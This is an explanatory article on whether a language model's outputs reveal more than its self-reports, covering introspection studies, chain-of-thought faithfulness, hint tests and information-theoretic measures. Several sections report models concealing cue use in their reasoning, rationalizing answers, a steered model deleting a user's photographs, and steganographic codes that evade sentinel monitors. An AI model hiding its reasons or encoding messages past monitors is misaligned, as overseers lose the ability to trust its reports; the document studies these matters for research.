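# Whether a model's outputs carry information its self-reports cannot express

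## What does it mean for an output to say more than a self-report?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. If a recruiter has a model rank job applicants and asks why it put one above another, the model will write a fluent paragraph in reply. That paragraph is a *self-report*, a statement by the model about itself, such as what it did, why, or what state it is in. A self-report that gives reasons for a particular answer is a *self-explanation*. The ranking itself is an *output*, meaning anything a model produces in doing a task: an answer, a decision, a text, or the probabilities behind them.

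*Surplus information* is what an observer can learn about a model from its outputs but not from its self-reports. For example, a recruiter who uses a model to rank applicants might notice after a few hundred rankings that applicants from one city keep ranking lower, even though the model's explanations never mentioned a city. Whether the model could have reported this pattern is a separate and much harder question.

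### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. Models actually work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, so researchers call these numbers *next-token probabilities*. To write, the system picks one token at random according to these probabilities (this is *sampling*), adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The probabilities contain more information than the finished text, because someone who reads only "all" can't tell that "the" was a close second.

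To turn input text into output probabilities, a model computes *activations*, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as long lists of numbers. Each layer of the network has one list for each position in the text. Researchers can read activations with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact from the activations alone. They can also change the activations by adding a *steering vector*, which pushes the model's behavior toward a concept.

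In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material. One common kind of fine-tuning uses hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions paired with suitable responses. When the model is in use, the developer usually places a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text, and the model continues from both.

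A model generates self-reports in this same way. When a user asks "Why did you give this essay a 4?", the model produces a likely continuation. Because the training text is full of people explaining their judgments, a plausible explanation is likely whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that introspective talk is often an illusion that models pick up from human examples, though that does not rule out genuine introspection on some occasions.

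### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each token joins the context once written, so the chain can help produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model that has written down 13 cm for the third side can use that number when it adds up the perimeter.

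An explanation that the user requests afterwards has no such role. The answer is already in the conversation, and the model writes new text that continues from it. The model can still draw on activations from earlier in the conversation, which may hold some trace of the original computation, but the explanation need not use it. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The model used a sort of lookup table for "something near 36 plus something near 60" and, at the same time, features that calculate the sum. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

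A chain of thought can also differ from the underlying process, even though the model writes it before the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on questions with two possible answers. A probe they trained on the activations at the last token before the reasoning began predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When they steered a model toward a wrong answer, its reasoning sometimes included a false premise that supported that answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.

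Even so, chains of thought can contribute to the answer. On logical deduction, the task where writing out the steps generally helped most, the probes of Cox and colleagues scored only 0.69 to 0.88. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between tasks in the far larger DeepSeek-R1. On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, a probe could predict the final answer long before a second model reading the chain of thought could, but on graduate-level science questions the two improved at almost the same pace. Even when the reasoning does contribute, it may stop contributing partway. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models typically settle on an answer well before the reasoning ends, and that the remaining steps leave its probability unchanged.

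Training explains part of the mismatch. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes that training rewards a chain of thought for the answer it leads to, whether or not it accurately describes the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues add that the mismatch is also structural, because a model computes along many routes at once while a sentence can follow only one. They call an explanation *faithful* if it identifies all the factors that causally mattered and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer, even if it doesn't mention every computation. They had a model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and it classified 21.7% as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that chains of thought are faithful.

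### A grader that explains every grade by clarity

Suppose a school has a model grade essays from 1 to 6, each in a fresh conversation, and explain each grade in one sentence. The model gives one essay a 5, saying "the argument is clear and easy to follow", and another a 3, saying "the middle paragraphs are confusing". A teacher checks a few dozen of these explanations against the essays and finds them fair.

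The teacher then collects a thousand grades and asks colleagues to rate every essay for clarity. Among essays the colleagues rated equally clear, the long ones average half a grade higher than the short ones, though no explanation mentioned length.

Nobody noticed the effect of length earlier because grades for equally clear essays vary anyway, say by about one grade either way, which hides a difference of half a grade. But with 400 long and 400 short essays, chance would typically shift the difference between the two averages by only about 0.07 of a grade, so a gap of 0.5 stands out. The effect is a property of the whole set of grades. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same pattern in sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. Each answer may look coherent alone, and the problem appears only when someone compares answers to users with different opinions.

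The teacher should still hesitate to call this a bias, because longer essays may contain more evidence or better examples, which a clarity rating would miss. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, measured the correlation between word count and real essay scores. On essays by American school students, it was 0.71 for human graders and 0.47 for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. On essays by English learners, it was 0.18 for the humans and 0.33 for the model. By itself, then, a correlation with length is weak evidence of bias, since human scores also rise with length, sometimes more strongly.

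A better test uses a *counterfactual input*. The teacher pads an essay with sentences that add nothing, resubmits it, and sees whether the grade goes up. Jadhav (2026) ran a similar test on writing style in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, varying the grammar, formality and phrasing of student responses while holding the correctness of the content constant. Both models in the study graded essays differently according to style, despite instructions in the prompt not to do so.

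### Omitted, contradicted, or beyond the model's power to report

The grader's explanations *omit* length. They would *contradict* the facts if the grader had written "length played no part in this grade". The teacher would then believe something false, rather than just not knowing that length affected the grade.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The principle sounds reasonable on its own, but the second choice contradicts it.

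Some explanations are hard to classify as either incomplete or false. Barez and colleagues class the 36 + 59 explanation as incomplete, in a category they call "lossy, not false". But carrying the one is a specific method, and if the model did not use it, the explanation is false as well as incomplete. The classification depends partly on how literally one reads the explanation.

The remaining possibility is that the model *cannot* report the fact, and here the word has two quite different senses.

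In the first sense the model has no access to the fact. The grader sees one essay per conversation and never sees its thousand grades side by side. Its parameters produce the tendency to reward length, but it does not follow that anything in its activations represents that tendency when it writes an explanation. (Psychologists have long studied comparable blind spots in people.)

In the second sense, a self-report cannot express a fact because stating it would take too many words. Length bias is easy to state, since "I favor long essays" takes four words. But suppose that each grade depended on several thousand features of phrasing, each with a small influence that shifted with all the others. A complete statement of the rule might be about as long as the model's list of parameters. Pres and colleagues note that an explanation has to be simpler than the system it explains, or it merely restates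 that system. Any usable explanation of such a grader would therefore leave something out. Philosophers discuss a related problem under the name of tacit knowledge.

The two senses call for different remedies. A grader that lacks access to its own length bias might state it immediately if the teacher pasted all thousand grades and word counts into the prompt, although it would then be analyzing data as any outsider could. The same data would not help a grader briefly state a rule that has no short statement.

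### Why "cannot" is the hardest claim to establish

A useful standard is that a model can report a fact if, under some way of asking, its answers depend on that fact, so that it affirms the fact when it is true and denies it when it is false. Merely producing the right sentence is a weak test, because a model can in principle produce any string of tokens. The grader could write "I favor long essays" by chance during sampling, or because a developer put the sentence in the system prompt. Under this standard, saying that a model cannot report a fact is a claim about every way of asking, and researchers only try some of them.

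Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) show in *Latent Introspection* that relying on a single question can be misleading. They steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model toward a concept, such as death or music, during the first part of a conversation. Then they removed the steering and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, which suggests that the model couldn't detect the injection. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The same document made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate, so there seems to be no way of asking that works well for every model.

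The accuracy of a self-report depends on the kind of fact being reported as well as the question. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. The model answered correctly 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, and 37.7% when they made it six layers later.

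*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a stronger candidate for real inability to report a state. Ferrara steered open models along a direction associated with descriptions of pain; whether a model feels anything in that state is a separate question. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials, compared with at most 29% when steered along a similar direction for sadness. A probe could tell the pain state from the sadness state almost perfectly. Yet the model never named the pain in 2,880 steered trials, and several other ways of asking did no better.

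Even this does not establish an unqualified "cannot". Ferrara gave smaller models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, a little extra training on 80 tasks, and they then reported the state correctly on every held-out task. The information had been present in a form that the models could use in a report. It seems fair to object that the trained model is a different model, and that the training gave it an ability it did not have before. A claim that a model cannot report something therefore needs to specify what stays fixed: the model's parameters, the range of questions, and the length of the reply.

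Correct self-reports need the same care. A grader might correctly answer "yes, I probably favor long essays" because its training text included articles about biased AI graders. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found this kind of problem in published tests of introspection, where models could often work out the right self-report from the input alone. When the input no longer gave away the answer, performance fell almost to chance.

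Being able to read a fact from a model also doesn't show that the model meant to convey the fact, believed it or hid it. Rubin and colleagues also ran their probe on an untrained network with random parameters. It identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with roughly 11% for guessing, even though an untrained network has no beliefs and nothing to hide. The essay grader's bias could likewise be just a product of training on human grades that rose with essay length. To show that the grader was concealing the bias, the teacher would need further evidence, for instance that the grader represents the bias internally and reports it only when it expects no consequences.

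## How can the extra information be defined and measured?

The teacher in the grading example learned about the length effect from a thousand grades but not from the explanations. Information theory can quantify that difference by measuring how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the *bit*, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

### A coin, an output and a report

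The *entropy* of an uncertain fact F, written H(F), is the average surprise of finding out what F is. In the standard definition, given in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), an outcome with probability P has a surprise of log(1/P). With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, since heads is a good guess, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

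*Mutual information* is the average amount by which an observation lowers entropy. It equals I(F; O) = H(F) − H(F | O), where H(F | O) is the uncertainty about F that remains once an observer has seen the output O. Surplus information is the same quantity for an observer who has already read the self-report R:

I(F; O | R) = H(F | R) − H(F | R, O)

Suppose a developer tosses a fair coin to decide whether to train a grader to favor long essays, and F is the result of the toss. The grader's output correctly indicates F 90% of the time, and its self-report does so 70% of the time. Their errors are independent given F, so a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the other.

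The report alone reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.881, so it gives about 0.12 bits. The output alone gives about 0.53. The two agree 66% of the time, and in those cases their shared answer is right 95% of the time, which leaves 0.27 bits of uncertainty. In the other 34% of cases, the output is right 79% of the time, which leaves 0.73 bits. An observer with both therefore has an average of 0.425 bits of uncertainty left. Adding the output to the report lowers the uncertainty from 0.881 to 0.425 bits, so the output's surplus is about 0.46 bits. This is less than 0.53 because the report already supplies some of the information in the output.

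The two accuracy rates alone don't determine the surplus. If the report were just a noisy copy of the output, repeating the output's answer three times out of four, it would still be right 70% of the time, but the surplus would be 0.41 bits.

A single output usually carries far less than 0.53 bits. With the essay grader's half-grade bias and one-grade scatter, one grade for a long essay gives only about 0.04 bits about F, even to a teacher who knows the average an unbiased grader would give. A hundred such grades together give nearly the whole bit.

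A surplus can also combine two kinds of information, which complicates its interpretation. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) show in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* that conditional mutual information is the sum of *unique* information, which is available from one source and not the other, and *synergistic* information, which appears only when an observer has both. By their definitions, the 0.456 bits in the coin example consist of 0.412 unique bits and 0.044 synergistic bits. The synergistic bits come from knowing whether the output and the report agree.

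The surplus can be entirely synergistic. Suppose the report and the output are independent random bits, and F is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The output alone gives no information about F, yet the surplus is a full bit. So a large surplus doesn't mean that someone could learn F from the output without the report.

### What a shared internal state implies

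The output and the report usually come from the same activations, but they can still contain different information. The *data-processing inequality* limits how much information each can carry over from those activations. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) states it as I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), meaning that no computation t on some data X can increase its mutual information with anything else.

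Let S be the model's internal state, and suppose that F affects the output and the report only through S. Then the output and the report, even together, cannot contain more information about F than S does. Random sampling of tokens adds noise but no information about F.

The inequality limits how much information about F the output and the report can each carry, but it doesn't determine which carries more. If S determines F completely, the output might give 0.53 bits and the report 0.12, or the other way round. A large surplus therefore shows that this report left the information out, but not whether another report from the same state could have included it.

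The inequality does rank them if the report depends only on the output. Suppose someone pastes a finished answer into a new conversation and asks the model to explain it. If F is something that happened only in the original run, such as which sentence the researchers altered, the explanation can't contain more information about F than the answer did. If F concerns the model's training, this argument fails because the model's parameters still carry traces of that training in the new conversation.

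Rubin and colleagues tested training checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, as well as finished models, and found an early checkpoint whose reports were far below their ceiling. The task was to name the altered sentence out of nine. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe on the activations found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. If the nine sentences are equally likely, F has 3.17 bits of entropy, and the probe's accuracy implies that the activations held at least 3.0 of them. By the end of training, the probe's accuracy had risen only to 99.1%, but the model's had risen to nearly 90%. Training had hardly raised the ceiling, but it had increased how much of the available information reached the answer.

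### Information that a particular reader can use

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. Suppose the output contains two random bits and F is their exclusive-or. The output determines F, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But an observer who reads only one of the bits learns nothing about F, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or differ from it.

Xu and colleagues point out that intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Mutual information is therefore suitable for asking whether outputs contain enough information in principle to identify a hidden prompt, but it greatly overstates what a human or another model will learn from them.

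Xu and colleagues therefore define *usable information*, also called V-information, relative to a set V of allowed predictors. Each predictor f takes an observation and returns probabilities for the possible values of F. Its loss is the surprise, under those probabilities, of the value that turns out to be true. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set achieves:

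H_V(F | O) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[O](F)

I_V(O → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | O)

Here H_V(F) is the lowest loss without any observation. V must include predictors that ignore the observation, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

Computation can raise usable information, as the exclusive-or of two bits shows. Suppose a reader receives both bits but can only weight them and add them up, as logistic regression does. No choice of weights beats a 50–50 guess at the exclusive-or, so the usable information is zero. If someone computes the exclusive-or first and gives the reader the result, the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

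Xu and colleagues describe processing as creating usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) holds that there is no violation because processing only makes existing information easier to use. This disagreement seems to be mostly about words, since nobody disputes the inequality as a theorem about mutual information. Finzi and colleagues make the more substantial point that the classical measures miss much of what matters to observers with limited computing power. By those measures, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules of its games and its learning algorithm are both short to describe, yet it learned superhuman play from them alone.

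This distinction matters for self-reports. The sentence "I favor long essays" may contain less Shannon information than a thousand grades, which also show how large the effect is and where it doesn't hold. But a teacher with no time for statistics can use the sentence immediately.

The usable version of surplus information comes from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*:

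I_V(O → F | R) = H_V(F | R) − H_V(F | R, O)

To estimate the extra information, an experimenter trains one predictor on the report alone and another on the report and the output together, then subtracts the second loss from the first. Scoring the output and the report separately and subtracting those scores gives a different quantity. In the coin example, the result is 0.41 bits instead of 0.46, and when F is the exclusive-or of the report and the output, it is 0 instead of 1.

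Hewitt and colleagues found that the choice affects results in practice. They measured how much information about parts of speech two layers of a language model contained beyond the identity of the word. The lower layer led by 0.04 bits (0.20 against 0.16) with the shortcut, but by 0.02 bits (0.22 against 0.20) when they conditioned on the word. *REV* (2022) uses the same quantity to measure how much new information a written explanation supplies in support of an answer. This penalizes explanations that merely restate the answer, which a simple accuracy test would reward.

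A stronger reader does not necessarily find a larger surplus. It might work out F from an obscure hint in the self-report, leaving the output nothing to add, while a weaker reader misses the hint and needs the output. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes a related point about internal representations, which can look different to a limited observer but identical to a more capable one.

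Usable information is also easier to estimate from samples than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long texts or activations. Xu and colleagues prove that, for typical sets of predictors, the error in estimates of usable information shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Very flexible predictors need more data because they can fit chance patterns in the sample.

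### One text, two readers

Researchers measure surplus information by comparing two texts, the report and the output, for one reader. They can also compare two readers of the same text. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, did this with product listings from the online marketplace Etsy. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each listing, then trained one model to predict these decisions from the listing and another to predict them without it. The difference in loss between the two models is the machine-usable information in the listing. It rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, over 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with human readers of the same listings, human-usable information hardly changed.

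Losses in bits are awkward when the readers are language models, because the probabilities of different models are hard to compare. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, therefore replace the loss with any *utility* u, a score for how good a response is. Let Y be the correct response to some task, X the context that a reader always sees, and Z the text under study. U_V(Y | X) is the highest average utility that any reader in V can reach from the context alone. *Generalized V-information* is the gain from also seeing the text:

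I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

If the utility is the logarithm of the probability that a reader gave to the correct response, the gain is ordinary V-information. If the utility is accuracy, the gain is in percentage points. *Simulatability gain*, which is how much better an observer predicts a model after reading its explanations, is a measure of this kind.

Whether the report adds information can depend on the choice of utility. In the coin example, an observer who has seen the output gains another 0.04 bits from the report, because agreement between the two makes the answer more certain. But the observer's best guess is always the one the output points to, so the report adds nothing when the utility is accuracy, which stays at 90%.

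Anwar and colleagues use this gain to study steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. They compare a *receiver*, a reader who may be able to decode the text, with a *sentinel*, a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know the code. Their *steganographic gap* is the difference between the two gains, and the normalized version divides this by the receiver's gain:

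gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalized gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose each reader answers 50% of questions correctly without the text. With it, the receiver reaches 90% and the sentinel 60%. The gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points. The normalized gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means the sentinel's gain is three quarters smaller than the receiver's. The normalized gap is meaningful only if the text improves the receiver's accuracy.

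Both versions depend on the choice of sentinel. A more capable sentinel may extract more information and shrink the gap, while a weaker one can produce a negative gap because it has more room to improve. In one test on summaries of loan applications, the receiver and the sentinel both predicted the loan decision with 88% accuracy after reading the summary, yet the normalized gap was −1. The summary had raised the receiver's accuracy by 11 points and the sentinel's, which started lower, by twice that.

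They also depend on the task. Anwar and colleagues tested one set of altered reasoning texts on two tasks. The gap was close to zero when readers had to predict the answer to a problem, but large when they had to tell whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. So an auditor who picks the wrong task can miss a hidden message.

In practice, researchers estimate the best achievable utility by prompting a model, which may not bring out its full ability. The measured gap will be too large if they underestimate the sentinel and too small if they underestimate the receiver. A positive gap also doesn't establish that anyone hid anything, because the sentinel may just be less capable. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several sentinels of increasing ability, because a gap that persists is better evidence of a code.

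### Measuring what a chain of thought contributes

Researchers studying chains of thought have mostly asked how much a reader can learn about the answer from the reasoning text. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, defines the usefulness of reasoning Z as I(Y; Z | X), the information it provides about the answer Y beyond what the question X provides. Guo had a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, read solutions to mathematics problems by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B one step at a time, and tracked its uncertainty about the answer. The uncertainty fell steadily when the solution was correct but, at least in the harder subjects, often stayed flat or rose when the solution was wrong.

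However, a reader can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Guo also computed the loss on the true answer, which V-information uses, and found that it didn't differ consistently between correct and incorrect solutions. The falling uncertainty may be a useful warning sign, but it's a doubtful measure of information about the correct answer.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask when reading a chain of thought helps a monitor detect some property Y of the output O, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They split the information between reasoning and output into two parts:

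I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Only the first part on the right helps the monitor. Reasoning that determined only a program's variable names would be informative about the program but useless for detecting cheating. A link between reasoning and output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. The link does not establish faithfulness either, since an after-the-fact justification that quotes the answer also has high mutual information with the answer.

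They also prove that reading the reasoning can raise even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)), with information measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the reasoning carries 0.007 bits of information about cheating, the gain is at most about 10 percentage points. A real monitor may do worse because it fails to work out from the reasoning what the model will output, or because it fails to recognize cheating even when it knows the output.

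To estimate I(O; Z | X), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues take 16 attempts at the same prompt and compare the log-probability of an output given its own reasoning with the log of its average probability across all 16 reasoning texts. The difference can never exceed log 16, or 4 bits per output, however informative the reasoning is. When they trained models under pressure from a monitor, the estimate correlated strongly with the monitor's accuracy on programming problems (0.84 on average), less so on mathematics (0.48), and hardly at all on translating theorems into the proof language Lean (0.08). So the estimate is not a dependable substitute for testing a monitor directly.

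In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) use conditional information to look for unacknowledged influences in a model's reasoning. They first have a language model mark which earlier steps logically support each later step. They then measure how much the other earlier steps still help predict the later step once the supporting steps are known. This measure has the same structure as surplus information, with the supporting steps in place of the report. Their unfaithfulness score is the share of the total predictive information that the supporting steps don't provide.

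To test the score, Liu and colleagues told a Qwen model that an expert considered its original answer correct, and instructed it not to acknowledge this. The score for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set. When they instead gave the model a secret outline, the score for the whole chain rose, most clearly on questions that combine several facts, where it went from 26% to 33%.

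These changes are in the expected direction, but the score for whole chains was already 18% to 26% without any hint. Some of that may be ordinary repetition of wording from one step to the next, and some may come from mistakes by the model that marks logical support. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent relation between the score and whether the answer was correct.

### What an experimenter has to fix first

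A statement such as "the output contains 0.46 bits more than the report" is incomplete until the experimenter specifies the fact, the reader, the report and the method used to obtain the report.

The fact F needs a probability distribution, because in Shannon's theory something that is not random carries no information. A particular grader either favors long essays or doesn't, so to measure information in bits, the teacher must either treat F as uncertain or study many graders, only some of which have the bias. This is one reason researchers so often alter a model themselves. An experimenter who picks the altered sentence at random knows both the true answer and its probability.

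The reader's training matters as well as its type. Rubin and colleagues trained each probe on 288 labeled examples, while the model answered without any. That advantage could explain part of the difference between 98.3% and 11.1%. Answers with chance accuracy can also have nonzero mutual information with the correct location. For example, a model that always named the sentence after the altered one would never be right, but a reader who noticed the pattern could recover the location nearly every time.

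Whether a model's outputs carry extra information can depend on what counts as the report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Ferrara altered the activations of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and asked the model whether anything had changed. It gave the same answer in every scorable trial, and a constant answer has zero entropy, so it carries no information. But the model's confidence in its answer was lower after a real change than after a sham one, and it separated the two with an AUC of 0.647. This confidence is extra information if the report is defined as the answer alone, but not if the report includes the confidence.

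Finally, asking a model about its state can change that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) examined numerical ratings that models give of their own emotional states. Steering the activations along emotional directions moved the ratings as expected, so the ratings depended on something internal. But they mostly matched the state that probes measured after the question, and did not track the state before it. The same rating therefore carries less information about F if F is defined as the earlier state than if it is defined as the later one.

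## Is an explanation unfaithful when it leaves out what changed the answer?

A researcher who alters a model's activations knows what they changed and can check whether the model reports it. The same approach works with prompts. If a researcher adds a suggestion to a question and the answer changes to match it, the researcher knows the suggestion influenced the answer and can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

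### How the hint test works

In this *hint test*, a researcher first asks the model an ordinary multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers B. The researcher then asks again with a cue that points to another option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and keeps the cases where the answer changes to the option in the cue. The score is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought mentions using the cue. If 40 out of 100 answers change this way, and 10 of those 40 chains of thought mention using the cue, the score is 25%.

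Other cues include made-up metadata that lists an answer, leaked grading code that accepts only one option, and a black square beside the right option in every worked example. A model may mention the professor in its chain of thought only to disagree, so researchers usually have a second model judge whether the first one admits using the cue.

The test assumes that the cue caused the change, but models can give different answers to the same question on different tries. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions with no cue. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included a cue pointing to the right answer, the model would have appeared to use the cue in those 16 cases without saying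 so.

### What models left out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they filled the prompt with worked examples that pushed the model toward a particular answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarizes their finding that the answers followed the bias, while the chains of thought gave other explanations and didn't mention it.

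*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with two models without that training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. When R1 used the cue, it mentioned doing so 39% of the time.

Anthropic wrote in its documentation for several later Claude models that such tests were no longer informative, because the models rarely used the cues any more. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on…*, a replication by an automated research system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found otherwise. It covered thirty models, including ten from Anthropic, ten from OpenAI and four from Google. All of them still followed cues, though less often when the cue was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models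 followed wrong cues at some of the highest rates and rarely mentioned doing so. However, OpenAI and Google show only a summary of the reasoning, as Anthropic does for its newer models, so the summaries may have left out mentions that were in the original reasoning.

All thirty models were more likely to admit using a cue when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points when the researchers removed questions that the models could occasionally answer unaided. Two studies can therefore get different scores for the same model just because one used more correct cues.

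Where a cue appears also affects how often a model says it is tailoring its answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models identically worded information about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Every model was less likely to state a decision to tailor its answer when the cue came through the tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). The models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it.

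### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought affects its answer at all. They took chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and cut them short, inserted mistakes, reworded them, or replaced them with dots. The model's dependence on its reasoning varied widely between tasks. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

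The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the model wasn't simply using the extra tokens as time to compute. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the phrasing. Larger models seemed to depend on their reasoning less. On seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did.

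The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* objects to calling this unfaithfulness. Suppose a model has to name the main language of Paris, and experimenters insert a claim into its reasoning that everyone in France speaks Italian. A model that can answer correctly without the reasoning will still answer "French", which counts against it because the answer didn't follow the reasoning. Larger models can answer more questions correctly without reasoning, so they will fail this test more often.

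In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) examined a measure that scores a model as more unfaithful the more often it gives the same answer with and without reasoning. A weak model that picks A for every question looks unfaithful on this measure because its answer never changes. To correct for this, they divided the rate of unchanged answers by the rate at which the model picks the same letter after the options are reordered. The corrected unfaithfulness score correlated strongly with accuracy, with an R² of 0.74 (where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), compared with 0.025 before the correction. This led them to doubt that the measure captures faithfulness.

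Some of that correlation seems to come from the correction itself. With four options, a model that always answers correctly never changes its answer after reasoning, but it picks the same letter after a shuffle only a quarter of the time. Its score is 1/0.25, or 4. A model that always picks A scores 1/1, and one that picks at random scores 0.25/0.25, so both get 1. The corrected score therefore rises with accuracy almost by construction.

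Human judgments of single answers show the opposite pattern. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, analyzed 1,303 chains of thought that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful. Their counts imply that 45% of the chains leading to wrong answers were unfaithful, compared with 14% of those leading to right answers. Both patterns could hold, because Bentham and colleagues compared models rather than single answers. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference between faithful and unfaithful chains, since a language model acting as judge could separate them with an AUC of 0.83 among right answers alone.

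A standard measure of dependence did much worse. It removes one reasoning step at a time and treats large changes in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness. On the 633 chains with the necessary data, its AUC against the human labels was 0.35, which is worse than guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out a missing step again, while a rationalization built around the answer depends on every step.

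### Incomplete or unfaithful?

An explanation that leaves out a cue might not be unfaithful. People also leave out many of the factors behind their decisions, as *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) developed this objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to Barez and colleagues. Both groups accept that a line of text has to compress what the network computes. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a missing hint may therefore show only that the explanation is accurate but incomplete.

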